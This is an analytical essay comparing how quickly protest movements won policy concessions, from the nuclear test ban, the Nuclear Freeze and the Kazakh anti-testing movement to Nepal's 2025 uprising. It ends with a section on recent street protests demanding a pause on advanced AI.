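In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War, announced high-level talks in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise required little change, because the latest American series of atmospheric tests had ended in November. The Soviet government broadcast the whole speech. Khrushchev later called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial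 Note*.

On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting that a treaty cover underground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The American government had proposed a ban that excluded underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had refused each time.

The talks opened on 15 July. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, described the first meeting in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev said he would not accept even one inspection. He joked that trusting the Americans not to spy would be like trusting a cat to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspections, and both sides accepted the idea that afternoon.

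The negotiators spent most of the ten days on smaller matters. The Americans and British had brought a draft from August 1962. On 17 July the Americans gave up a clause that allowed peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviet side accepted a right to withdraw from the treaty. Soviet negotiators also stopped asking for a non-aggression pact as part of the deal. The three delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July.

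Leaving out underground tests best explains why the talks were so short, because it removed the dispute that had blocked agreement since 1958. But that option had been available for four years, so it doesn't explain why Khrushchev finally accepted it. The missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to reduce tension, and the speech gave Khrushchev grounds to think that Kennedy was serious. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was developing its own bomb and would refuse to sign. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a treaty would put pressure on China in particular.

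Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, rather than officials, with persuading the president. Wiesner knew Kennedy well, but the documents suggest that the spread of nuclear weapons was also a central concern for Kennedy. Protest probably had more influence on which tests the treaty banned than on when the governments agreed. The treaty ended most fallout, which had frightened the public, but had almost no effect on the arms race. At the first meeting, Khrushchev told Harriman that a ban would mainly reassure the public that the air would not be contaminated further.

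### A fast ratification and its price

The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it 50 days later by 80 votes to 19. Cousins ran a citizens' committee that campaigned for ratification. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, less than three months after the talks began. Only three governments had to ratify it first, and the result was in serious doubt only in the United States.

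American military leaders could have ruined the 1963 test ban treaty's chances by testifying against it. They accepted it on condition that underground testing continued, and in August the Defense Department was already preparing larger underground tests. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but point out that it made underground testing routine. France and China never signed it. China conducted its first test in 1964 and 22 more in the atmosphere by 1980.

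The partial ban also removed the campaigners' most persuasive argument, because parents no longer had the same reason to worry about fallout in milk. Women Strike for Peace turned its attention to the Vietnam War. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996.

### The Nuclear Freeze

In April 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg published a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both countries would stop together, so opponents could not easily dismiss the idea as one-sided disarmament.

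Supporters of a nuclear freeze began with local votes. The activist Randall Kehler collected 12,000 signatures to put the proposal on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, where 59% of voters supported it in November 1980. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study of the movement's effect on the White House, reports that the freeze won majorities in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day.

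The movement grew partly because, in his first year in office, Reagan ordered new missiles and bombers and some of his officials talked about fighting a limited nuclear war. On 12 June 1982, demonstrators marched to Central Park in New York to demand a nuclear freeze. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, estimates the crowd at one million, while the caption of an agency photograph beside the article gives about 750,000. Even the lower figure would have made the march one of the largest demonstrations in American history.

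More than 18 million Americans voted on a freeze that year, and 60% of them supported it, according to Cortright's account for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre. Maar counts nine states that held votes and Cortright ten, but they agree that only Arizona rejected the proposal. None of the votes bound the federal government.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202, in favour of a version that Reagan supported. The Democrats gained 26 seats in November, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. But by then its text had grown from 16 lines to 152, and it asked the president only to decide "when and how" to seek a freeze. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that hawks and doves could read anything they wanted into it. Later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, and in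 the autumn the Senate rejected the freeze.

Campaigners achieved more by opposing the MX missile directly. The original plan was to move 200 missiles around a huge area of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Mormon leaders and the Western Shoshone nation joined peace groups in opposing it, and the government abandoned the mobile bases. After several years of lobbying, Congress limited the programme to 50 missiles in 1985. Some members had also agreed to vote for the MX only if Reagan took a more flexible position in arms talks, which he did in late 1983. Cortright, who led SANE at the time, admits that the talks still made almost no progress until the Soviet leadership changed.

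### What the White House documents show

Maar found many memos about the freeze movement in Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". On 16 April another official, Red Cavaney, warned that the issue was "rapidly gaining momentum" and would lead to summer demonstrations. He advised against mocking the movement's supporters, because many held their beliefs for moral reasons.

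By late May the White House had a group to oppose the freeze in the media. One aide suggested adopting the word "freeze" to "win the propaganda battle". Officials also campaigned against the state votes. Nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983, and staff circulated 26 ideas for responding to it.

These documents are strong evidence that the movement worried the White House, but much weaker evidence that it changed nuclear policy, because the memos Maar quotes mostly discuss how to defend that policy. Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, is an example. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him in July 1982 as a reply to the freeze. When Reagan announced the plan in March 1983, he could claim to have his own way of ending the nuclear threat. Maar thinks this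 took away much of the movement's momentum. The plan also added another costly weapons programme.

### Did the movement change Reagan's mind?

Reagan's language became milder. On 16 January 1984 he imagined a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, talking with an American couple, Jim and Sally, about their children. Nine days later he told Congress that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Cortright and Maar credit the movement with this change. They are right that Mikhail Gorbachev could not have caused it, since he did not become Soviet leader until March 1985.

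However, Reagan had used almost the same words about nuclear war in a radio address on 17 April 1982, the day after Cavaney's memo. That timing supports the view that public pressure influenced what he said, but it also means that the change began before the march in New York. The change was also uneven. In March 1983, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech that attacked the freeze.

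Some historians think Reagan was following his own convictions. Paul Lettow, for example, argues that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan left most nuclear policy to advisers who disliked arms control. Both could be true, because a president who privately hated nuclear weapons might have needed public pressure to overrule his advisers.

Reagan said in January 1984 that America's restored strength allowed it to negotiate. The timing fits, because the first new American missiles had reached Europe two months earlier. Another historian, Beth Fischer, points to a NATO exercise in November 1983. The exercise reportedly made some Soviet officials fear a real attack, and their reaction frightened Reagan when he learned of it.

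Reagan also faced an election in November 1984. About 70% of Americans supported a freeze, and so did every major Democratic candidate. The movement probably gave him a reason to sound peaceful that year, whatever he privately believed. He then won 49 of the 50 states, so a milder tone may have been all he needed to offer.

### The INF Treaty

The movement has a weaker claim to credit for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe and the American Pershing II and cruise missiles that NATO had deployed in response. Millions of Europeans had marched against the American missiles, but NATO began deploying them in November 1983.

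Cortright told the German Greens in 1987 to claim the INF Treaty as their own victory, because it removed both sides' missiles, as the protesters had demanded. But if the protesters had stopped the deployment, NATO would have had no such missiles to trade for the Soviet SS-20s, so their defeat in 1983 may have helped make the treaty possible.

Protest may also have helped by prompting an offer from Reagan, since even an insincere offer can benefit a movement if the other side later accepts it. In November 1981, a few weeks after about a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. Most observers thought he expected a refusal, because he was offering to give up weapons that were not yet in place. When Gorbachev decided in 1987 that he wanted an agreement, Reagan's proposal was already public and would have been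 embarrassing to withdraw.

The talks would still probably have remained stuck without Gorbachev. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and in February 1987 he stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Charlie Harrison, who has studied protests against technology, similarly estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points, but the chance of the later treaties by only 5 to 15.

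### A Soviet halt that nobody matched

In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. SANE and the Freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures in three months for a joint halt. A year later the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union kept to its halt, but the Senate did not agree. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

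American activists protested at the nuclear test site in Nevada, where police arrested more than 13,000 people between 1985 and 1988, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. The protests did not stop the tests, but they helped inspire a much more successful movement in Soviet Kazakhstan.

### Nevada-Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests near the city of Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan since 1949, more than 100 of them above ground. In February 1989, two underground tests leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov was due to read his poems on Kazakh television later that month. Instead, he told viewers about the leaks and called a public meeting.

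About 5,000 people came to the meeting in the Kazakh capital, Alma-Ata, on 28 February. They founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the main American and Soviet test sites, and demanded an end to testing at both. More than a million people signed its petition. Gorbachev's reforms had made such a campaign possible. That spring, Suleimenov won a seat in the new Soviet parliament, where he could raise the issue in public.

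The Soviet authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned at Semipalatinsk that year. They still held four after the movement began, the last on 19 October. Coal miners in Karaganda, who had gone on strike in July, threatened to strike again if the tests continued. Their threat gave the government reason to expect serious disruption as well as petitions.

It took almost two more years for the Semipalatinsk test site to close officially. In October 1990, Kazakhstan banned test sites on its territory in its declaration of sovereignty, and the Soviet Union held its last nuclear test that month on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed Semipalatinsk by decree on 29 August 1991. A coup against Gorbachev had failed eight days earlier, leaving Moscow too weak to object.

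The movement very likely deserves most of the credit for the cancelled tests, because no other change in early 1989 explains as well why testing stopped at this site. The site's closure depended more on the collapse of Soviet power, although Nazarbayev might not have made it a priority if the movement hadn't demanded it. Unlike American protesters, Kazakh protesters lived in a republic whose leaders were taking power from the government that ran the tests. Opposing the site helped those leaders show that Kazakhstan could make its own decisions.

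### The American halt of 1992

On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to all Soviet nuclear tests. The loss of Semipalatinsk made testing harder but did not force him to stop, since he could still have used Novaya Zemlya. He was also responding to President George H. W. Bush, who had promised a week earlier to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons. Bush had not offered to stop testing, and his government planned more tests in Nevada.

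Congress matched the Soviet halt against Bush's wishes. Mike Kopetski, a Democrat from Oregon, had visited the Nevada protests while running unsuccessfully for the House in 1988, and peace activists helped him win a seat in 1990. In the autumn of 1991 he introduced a bill to stop American tests for a year. The House passed it easily. To win over the Senate, supporters shortened the halt to nine months and allowed a limited number of tests afterwards, but the bill also required talks on a treaty and an end to testing after 1996. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 26.

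Bush opposed the measure, but its supporters had attached it to a spending bill that included about $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. With an election a month away, he signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The United States had held its last test nine days earlier.

A similar Soviet offer had failed in 1986, when many senators still saw the Soviet Union as a dangerous enemy. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia had continued the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Kazakh protest helped create the conditions for an American halt, but the end of the Cold War mattered more. American activists contributed a bill that supporters had been refining since 1986 and a congressman determined to pass it.

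An invented example shows why governments put time limits on one-sided test halts. Suppose a government loses 1 point for each month that it stops testing alone and gains 30 if its rival joins in. It loses at most 6 points in a six-month halt, so the halt is worth trying if the chance that the rival will match it is above 20% (6 ÷ 30). An 18-month halt, about as long as Gorbachev's first one, needs a chance above 60%. Protest in the rival country can raise that chance. Gorbachev's million-signature petition was an encouraging sign of such protest, but he needed a majority in the Senate.

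### How long each step took

Each interval in the table starts from SANE's first advertisement in November 1957, the New York march of June 1982 or the founding of Nevada-Semipalatinsk in February 1989. The intervals show elapsed time, whether or not protest caused the policy step. The starting point matters a great deal for the test ban, because counting from the women's strike of 1961 would shorten the time to a signed treaty to 21 months.

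| Step | Test ban | Freeze | Nevada-Semipalatinsk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change of tone | Kennedy's speech: 5 years 7 months | Reagan's speeches of January 1984: 1 year 7 months | Tests cancelled during 1989: within 10 months |
| One-sided halt | Soviet halt of March 1958: 4½ months | Soviet halt of August 1985: 3 years 2 months | Soviet halt of October 1991: 2 years 7 months |
| Matching halt | Joint halt in late 1958: about 1 year | None | American law of October 1992: 3 years 7 months |
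| Signed treaty | August 1963: 5 years 9 months | INF Treaty, December 1987: 5 years 6 months | Comprehensive ban, September 1996: 7 years 7 months |
| Entry into force | October 1963: 5 years 11 months | June 1988: almost 6 years | Not in force |

Halts generally came sooner than treaties because one leader could order them without first agreeing with other countries on how to detect cheating. They were also easier to end, and both superpowers resumed testing in 1961. The halt of the 1990s, however, has lasted. President Bill Clinton extended it in July 1993, and in 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, giving it 48 of the 67 votes it needed. The treaty cannot enter into force until the United States and several other countries ratify it. Even so, the United States conducted no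 more nuclear tests that century after Congress cut off funding in 1992. The treaty's network of 321 monitoring stations is also now used to detect explosions, although the ban is not yet legally binding.

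## What the fast cases had in common

In seven of the cases so far, a government gave way within eleven days of mass protest. The table compares them with the Iraq War protests, which won no concessions from the US or British governments, and three nuclear campaigns that took months or years.

| Case | Trigger | Demand | Who could concede alone | Allies in government or business | Mass protest to announcement | Announcement to binding act | Protest deaths before announcement | Did it last? |
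| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong, 2019 | Extradition bill | Drop the bill | City's leader | Some business groups | 6 days | 130 days | None known | The bill stayed dead, but Beijing imposed a security law |
| Germany, 2011 | Fukushima accident | Close reactors | Chancellor, with five friendly state governments | Greens and Social Democrats | 2 days | 4 days to shutdown orders, 108 to the law | None | Yes |
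| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Senate vote due | Drop the bills | Senate majority leader, for PIPA | Technology companies, members of both parties | 2 days | None, the bills expired | None | Yes, for site blocking |
| ACTA, 2012 | Poland about to sign | Reject the treaty | Polish prime minister, for Poland | Members of the European Parliament | 10 days | 152 days | None | Yes |
| Georgia, 2023 | Foreign-agents bill | Drop the bill | Ruling party | The president, who had little power | 2 days | 1 day | None | No, it became law in 2024 |
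| Kenya, 2024 | Tax bill | Drop the bill | President | Opposition MPs | 8 days | Same day | At least 22 | In part |
| China, 2022 | Fire in Urumqi | End lockdowns | Xi and a few colleagues | Li Qiang, by one account | 11 days | Same day | None known | Yes |
| Iraq War, 2003 | Planned invasion | Do not invade | Bush, and Blair for British troops | Labour rebels | No concession | None | None known | |
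| Test ban, from 1957 | Fallout | Stop all tests | Nobody, for a treaty | Kennedy's science adviser | About 1 year, to a joint halt | About 5 years, to a treaty in force | None known | The treaty did, the halt did not |
| Nuclear Freeze, from 1982 | New weapons | Joint freeze | Nobody | House Democrats | No freeze | None | None known | |
| Kazakhstan, 1989 | Leaks from two tests | Stop testing | Soviet government | Kazakhstan's leaders | Within 10 months | About 2 years | None known | Yes |

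Germany's two days are counted from the human chain of 12 March, although the Fukushima accident did far more than the chain to prompt Merkel's announcement. Kenya is the only one of the seven cases where police had killed protesters before the government gave way, so governments can give way quickly without protesters being killed.

### Testing the conditions

The table includes these seven cases because they were fast. If even one of them lacked a condition, that condition is not necessary for fast change, but a feature that all seven share may simply be common among protests in general. For example, if 80% of all protests ask a government to stop something, seven protests picked at random would all do so 21% of the time (0.8⁷). If only 30% of protests did, the chance would be about 0.02%, and the shared feature would be much stronger evidence of a link with speed.

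| Condition | Fast cases that had it | Present in Iraq, 2003? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leader or body could concede | 7, counting Germany | Yes | Looks necessary for speed, but not enough |
| A demand to stop something | 7 | Yes | Looks necessary for speed, but not enough |
| Unexpected breadth of opposition | 6 | Mostly not | Probably the most helpful |
| A near deadline | 5 | Yes | Helps, but can backfire |
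| A ready alternative | 6, and China in part | Yes | Matters mainly for settled policies |
| Organisation built beforehand | 2 clearly | Yes | Not necessary |
| A split among those in power | 1 clearly | Yes | Helps if the dissenters can block the decision |
| A focusing event | 2 | No | Unsettled |

Every fast concession came from someone who could act alone or nearly alone. Merkel fits least well, but her party and its Bavarian sister party led all five of the state governments she needed. The nuclear campaigns fit the same pattern, since one leader could halt his own country's tests while a treaty took years. The Iraq War shows that the power to act alone isn't enough, because Bush and Blair could both have changed course but neither wanted to.

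All seven crowds also wanted the government to stop something. It is hard to say whether this matters in its own right, because stopping a policy usually takes one decision and creating one takes several. In Hong Kong, though, Carrie Lam could both suspend her bill and appoint an independent inquiry into the police on her own authority. She suspended the bill within a week but never granted the inquiry. So a demand to create something can fail even when one person could grant it, although Lam also depended on the police to keep order and had an obvious reason not to investigate them.

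Unexpectedly broad protest separates the successes from Iraq better than any other factor in the list. The best evidence comes from governments that faced similar protests twice. Ruto kept his taxes in 2023, when the crowds came largely from opposition areas, but gave way in 2024, when people in his own strongholds joined in. Georgian Dream retreated when a crowd surprised it, then held firm against a bigger one it had expected. Other things also changed between each pair of protests. Nobody recorded what these governments expected beforehand, and it is easy to call a crowd surprising once the government has given in. Germany is the exception, because its government knew the anti-nuclear movement well and the shock came from the accident.

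A deadline helps protesters know when to turn up. Protesters in Hong Kong, Germany, the United States, Georgia and Kenya all had one near. But Poland suspended ratification of ACTA eight days after signing it in the middle of the protests, and China's leaders faced no vote. Deadlines also force a decision without favouring either answer. An approaching election made Merkel yield, and probably made Georgian Dream press on in 2024.

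When a government drops a bill, the existing law stays in place, so having an alternative ready matters mostly when a government abandons a policy already in force. Germany and China both did this quickly. Germany could return to a phase-out that power companies had worked under for eight years, while China had only rough plans for reopening and millions of unvaccinated old people. Preparation seems to have affected the harm done more than the speed of the change.

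Earlier organisation was clearest in Germany and in the campaign against SOPA. The young Kenyans had no leader or party behind them, and the Chinese protesters were even less organised. The marches against the Iraq War were planned for three months in hundreds of cities but won no quick concession. Organisation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick concession, although it may help a movement defend what it has won.

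Senator Wyden's opposition to PIPA mattered because he could force its supporters to find 60 votes. Blair faced a large revolt in his own party and lost three ministers, but the Conservatives supplied the votes he needed. Dissent within a ruling party makes a concession likely only if the leaders need the dissenters' support. Scholars still dispute whether there was a split in China.

Only Germany and China reversed settled policies, and both did so after a focusing event. The other five governments dropped new measures without one. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of settled policies, but two cases are too few to establish it, and zero-COVID was already failing before the fire.

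None of these eight conditions measures how badly the government wanted the policy, which could easily matter more than most of them. Tusk lost little by abandoning ACTA, whereas Blair could not have backed down without deserting an ally when his troops were already in the Gulf. But we would need to know how much a government cares before it decides, which is difficult. If we judge only afterwards, we can explain any refusal by concluding that the government must have cared a lot.

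### Nepal, September 2025

The list of conditions is not based on Nepal, where young protesters forced the government to lift a ban on social media in one day and brought the government down in two days.

Nepal's social media ban came from a dispute over registration. The government wanted each platform to appoint a compliance officer, a grievance officer and a local contact, and to accept rules on moderating content. *Nepal lifts social media ban in wake of deadly crackdown* (Prasain, 2025) reports that the big foreign companies refused. On 4 September Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp.

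Young Nepalis had spent weeks on those platforms mocking the wealth of politicians' children. *From Streets to Discord* (Mulmi, 2025) describes a country where 56% of people were under thirty, more than a fifth of those aged 15 to 24 were unemployed, and the leaders' average age was seventy. Those leaders thought only a minority shared the anger online. On 6 September Sudan Gurung, who had founded a charity called Hami Nepal after the 2015 earthquake, called for a protest. Organisers coordinated it on Discord, a chat service the government had just blocked.

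Thousands marched to parliament in Kathmandu on 8 September, many in school uniform. After some stormed the building, security forces fired live ammunition. They killed 19 people that day by most counts, although Online Khabar's *Gen Z upended the old order. A year later, what has changed?* (2026) gives 21. That evening the cabinet lifted the ban. Internet providers started restoring access before the regulator sent a formal order, because a minister had said they could.

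The concession came too late to calm the protests. *Nepal PM resigns as anti-corruption protests escalate* (Ford, 2025) reports that the next day crowds defied a curfew and Oli resigned. The crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court, party offices and politicians' homes. A government committee later counted 77 dead and put the damage at 84.45 billion rupees, or nearly $586 million, according to The Kathmandu Post's *One year of visceral adrenaline rush* (2026).

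On 10 September, 7,586 people voted on Discord for an interim leader and chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The constitution did not allow her to take the post, because she had been chief justice and was not a member of parliament. President Ram Chandra Poudel appointed her anyway two days later, citing a "doctrine of necessity", and dissolved parliament.

| What to time | Nepal, 2025 | Length |
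| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger to mass protest | Ban on 4 September, to the march of 8 September | 4 days |
| Mass protest to announcement | Cabinet lifted the ban on 8 September | Same day |
| Announcement to restored access | Providers began unblocking that evening | Same day |
| Mass protest to the prime minister's resignation | 8 September, to 9 September | 1 day |
| Mass protest to a new election | 8 September 2025, to 5 March 2026 | 178 days |
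| Did it hold a year or more later? | The ban does not seem to have returned, but the government has since tightened other rules on media | |

### Where the conditions fit Nepal, and where they fail

The lifting of the ban fits the pattern well. The cabinet could do it alone, the protesters wanted something stopped, and the alternative was simply to unblock the sites. The breadth of the anger surprised the leadership. No election or vote was near, and the organisers had only days to prepare, which supports the view that fast change requires neither a deadline nor long preparation.

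Nepal's government also blocked TikTok in November 2023 and restored it nine months later, after the company promised to comply with Nepali rules. This ban was smaller, but without mass protest it took far longer to end. In March 2025, supporters of the former monarchy held a violent protest in which two people died, but they won nothing. Their movement had little popular support, as Mulmi points out, and restoring a king would have required much more than one cabinet decision.

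The conditions explain Oli's fall much less well. His coalition joined the two largest parties in parliament, and none of the conditions would lead us to expect it to collapse a day after granting the crowd's most immediate demand. The home minister resigned on the evening of the killings and other ministers left the next day, but these splits followed the crisis, so they cannot have started it. The government also caused the focusing event itself. People had been protesting about a ban and corruption, and after 8 September they were also protesting about the deaths of teenagers.

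Kenya's case suggests that the eight conditions omit an important one, whether soldiers will protect the government. Protesters broke into Kenya's parliament too, and police killed people outside, but Ruto sent in the army that evening and stayed in office. *One year of Nepal's Gen Z uprising* (2026), an opinion essay in Online Khabar, calls Nepal's army a "silent spectator" to the burning. The army took charge of security only after Oli had resigned. Soldiers' willingness to protect a government probably predicts its survival better than any of the eight conditions, which came from cases where most leaders kept their jobs.

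Nepal is also a limited test, because it too is well known for having succeeded. It can show that a condition is unnecessary, but only a random sample of protests could show whether the conditions predict which protests will succeed.

### What the new governments changed

Karki took office promising to act on corruption and hold a judicial inquiry into the violence (Human Rights Watch, *Nepal*, 2026). In December her government signed an agreement with youth groups recognising the revolt as a "people's movement" (The Wire, *Hundred days later, September Gen Z revolt receives mixed reviews*). Many protesters had expected more. Mukesh Awasti, a 22-year-old who lost a leg after security forces shot him, told the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, "I gave up everything, but nothing has changed."

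Karki held the election on time. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, less than four years old, won 182 of the 275 seats, and Balendra Shah, a 36-year-old rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister on 27 March 2026. Police arrested Oli and his former home minister the next morning, after an inquiry recommended prosecuting Oli for negligence, DW reported. By July police had released both without charge while the investigation continued, according to The Star's *100 days of fast change, few words* (2026).

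Some of Shah's reforms are concrete. The Himalayan Times (2026) credits his government with cutting the number of ministries to 18, saving 20 billion rupees a year, and with removing party-affiliated unions from public offices and universities. The government also finished clearing a backlog of 2.7 million driving licences, a job Karki's government had begun. *Some right moves, many wrong ones*, an assessment by the Singapore research institute ISAS, praises such measures but urges the government to control its speed.

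Justice for the dead has moved much more slowly. A panel found no basis for charging senior security officials, because forensic evidence was missing and the panel could not identify who had fired the fatal shots (The Kathmandu Post, *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security chiefs over September killings*, 2026). A year after the uprising, injured protesters and bereaved families said the government had broken its promises of medical care and jobs (The Kathmandu Post, *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics*, 2026).

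In June 2026 the new government made registration and official permission compulsory for streaming services, according to Online Khabar's Nepali edition. The Kathmandu Post's *Proposed media law sets penalties from apologies to press pass suspension* (2026) describes a government plan to take press passes from journalists for severe violations. These measures are much milder than the 2025 ban on 26 platforms, but that ban also began as a way of enforcing registration. The protest ended the ban without settling what governments may demand of online services.

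### Why speed and durability pull apart

The veto-player argument also applies to durability, since how long a concession lasts depends largely on how many people must agree to bring the policy back. Georgian Dream could withdraw its bill and later pass it again without anyone else's consent.

Concessions can last much longer when other bodies must agree to reverse them. In an invented example, a government has a 30% chance each year of trying to revive a policy it dropped. If it can act alone, the concession has a 34% chance of surviving for three years (0.7³). If two other bodies must also agree, and each independently does so half the time, the yearly risk of reversal falls to 7.5% and the chance of surviving three years rises to 79% (0.925³). But if the same two bodies had also needed to approve the concession, it would have come later, if at all.

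Some of the fastest concessions are also fragile, because the government already intends to try again, as in Georgia. Quick announcements may also be vague. Lam "suspended" her bill and Reid "postponed" a vote, and either could have tried again if the pressure had faded.

Acting quickly also creates legal weaknesses. A court ruled that the shutdown of the Biblis nuclear plant was unlawful, and Germany's phase-out survived the ruling only because parliament had passed a proper law in the meantime.

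### What made some fast changes last

The defeats of PIPA and ACTA were both quick and lasting because one person or body could stop each measure, while many had to agree to revive it. Reid could take PIPA off the Senate's calendar without a vote. Bringing it back would have taken 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president's signature. The European Parliament could likewise reject ACTA by itself, but it needed the member states to make the treaty binding. A movement that wants to stop something is most likely to win quickly and durably where new policies are hard to make.

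In other cases, events made the old policy impractical to restore. Within weeks of China ending its zero-Covid policy, about nine in ten people had caught the virus, and it was too late for lockdowns to prevent those infections. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk test site and then left the Soviet Union, so Moscow could not reopen it.

Germany's reversal had neither advantage in March 2011. The suspended reactors still worked, and the chancellor who had paused the extension could have let the pause lapse. The reversal lasted because the government turned the pause into a law with fixed closing dates, and the main opposition parties voted for it. A new government was therefore unlikely to reopen the question, and power companies began planning for closure. Turning the pause into law took 108 days, during which an election defeat and large marches kept up the pressure. The Kenyan and Georgian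 protesters had much less to hold their governments to after the protests ended.

A government also has less need to revive a policy if it can get what it wants another way, as Ruto did with other taxes. This does not always help the protesters. Beijing imposed a broader law on Hong Kong, and the extradition bill was not revived, but the protesters got less than they had asked for.

Nepal's protesters may soon face the choice between speed and durability. Shah's cabinet has proposed a commission that could pardon people for lesser offences committed during the uprising. It would set up the commission by ordinance, a decree that takes effect before parliament votes on it. Courts would keep the murder and armed robbery cases, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z ordinance before President may pardon protesters* (2026). In early December 2026 the president held back this ordinance and another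 on press regulation. Sources in his office said both needed proper scrutiny by parliament (The Kathmandu Post's *President clears tourism ordinance, stalls two on press and Gen Z protests* (2026)). An act of parliament would keep the accused waiting longer, but a later cabinet would find it harder to undo.

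## Protest over advanced AI and how governments have responded

Protests over advanced AI have grown from two people outside a London office in 2023 to about 1,000 at a march to Downing Street in November 2026. That is tiny compared with the crowds in Hong Kong, Georgia or Kenya. Governments have still responded, mostly with speeches and voluntary agreements. The timing suggests that warnings from AI company staff and approaching elections influenced them more than the marches did.

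### From open letters to marches

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no laboratory paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a shorter statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a pause.

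PauseAI, a campaign group founded that spring in the Netherlands, held street protests to demand a pause. Its British branch began with only Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller standing outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot (2026), *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). PauseAI groups in several countries protested on 21 October 2023, and another protest was planned at Bletchley Park for 1 November, when the British government's AI summit opened there (*Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023)).

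Progress was slow until September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The same day Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK, said the message suddenly "clicks", and Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined the group's campaign within days.

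### What each group wants

The protesters share a dislike of how fast AI is moving, but their demands differ a great deal in who could grant them.

| Strand | Demand | Who could grant it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | A worldwide halt to training the most advanced models | Several governments together |
| Freeze | A halt to AI development in the United States while Congress writes rules | Congress and the president |
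| Superintelligence ban | A prohibition on building superintelligence | Each country's lawmakers, or a treaty |
| Democratic control | Regulation and binding citizens' assemblies | The British government and parliament |
| Jobs | Limits on replacing workers with AI | Employers or lawmakers |
| Children | Limits on minors' use of chatbots | AI companies or lawmakers |
| Data centres | Refusal of a particular project | A local council or a minister |

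PauseAI UK wants a treaty that temporarily stops the training of the most advanced models and sets binding rules for developing them, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Irreplaceable, an American non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August 2026, demands a freeze on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. It invokes the 1982 march in Central Park for a nuclear freeze but does not mention that neither superpower adopted one.

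A ban on superintelligence is narrower than a pause, because it would let companies keep improving ordinary AI products. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. It is hard to decide which models to prohibit, because nobody knows in advance which one will be superintelligent.

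Pull the Plug, a British group, objects mainly to who controls AI. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, it calls for more democratic oversight and regulation, and complains of copyright theft, surveillance and environmental damage. In February 2026 it joined PauseAI UK in a coalition that asked the British government to support a global pause on frontier research and to carry out the decisions of citizens' assemblies on AI (MLex, *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt*, 2026). These demands could conflict, because an assembly might decide against a pause.

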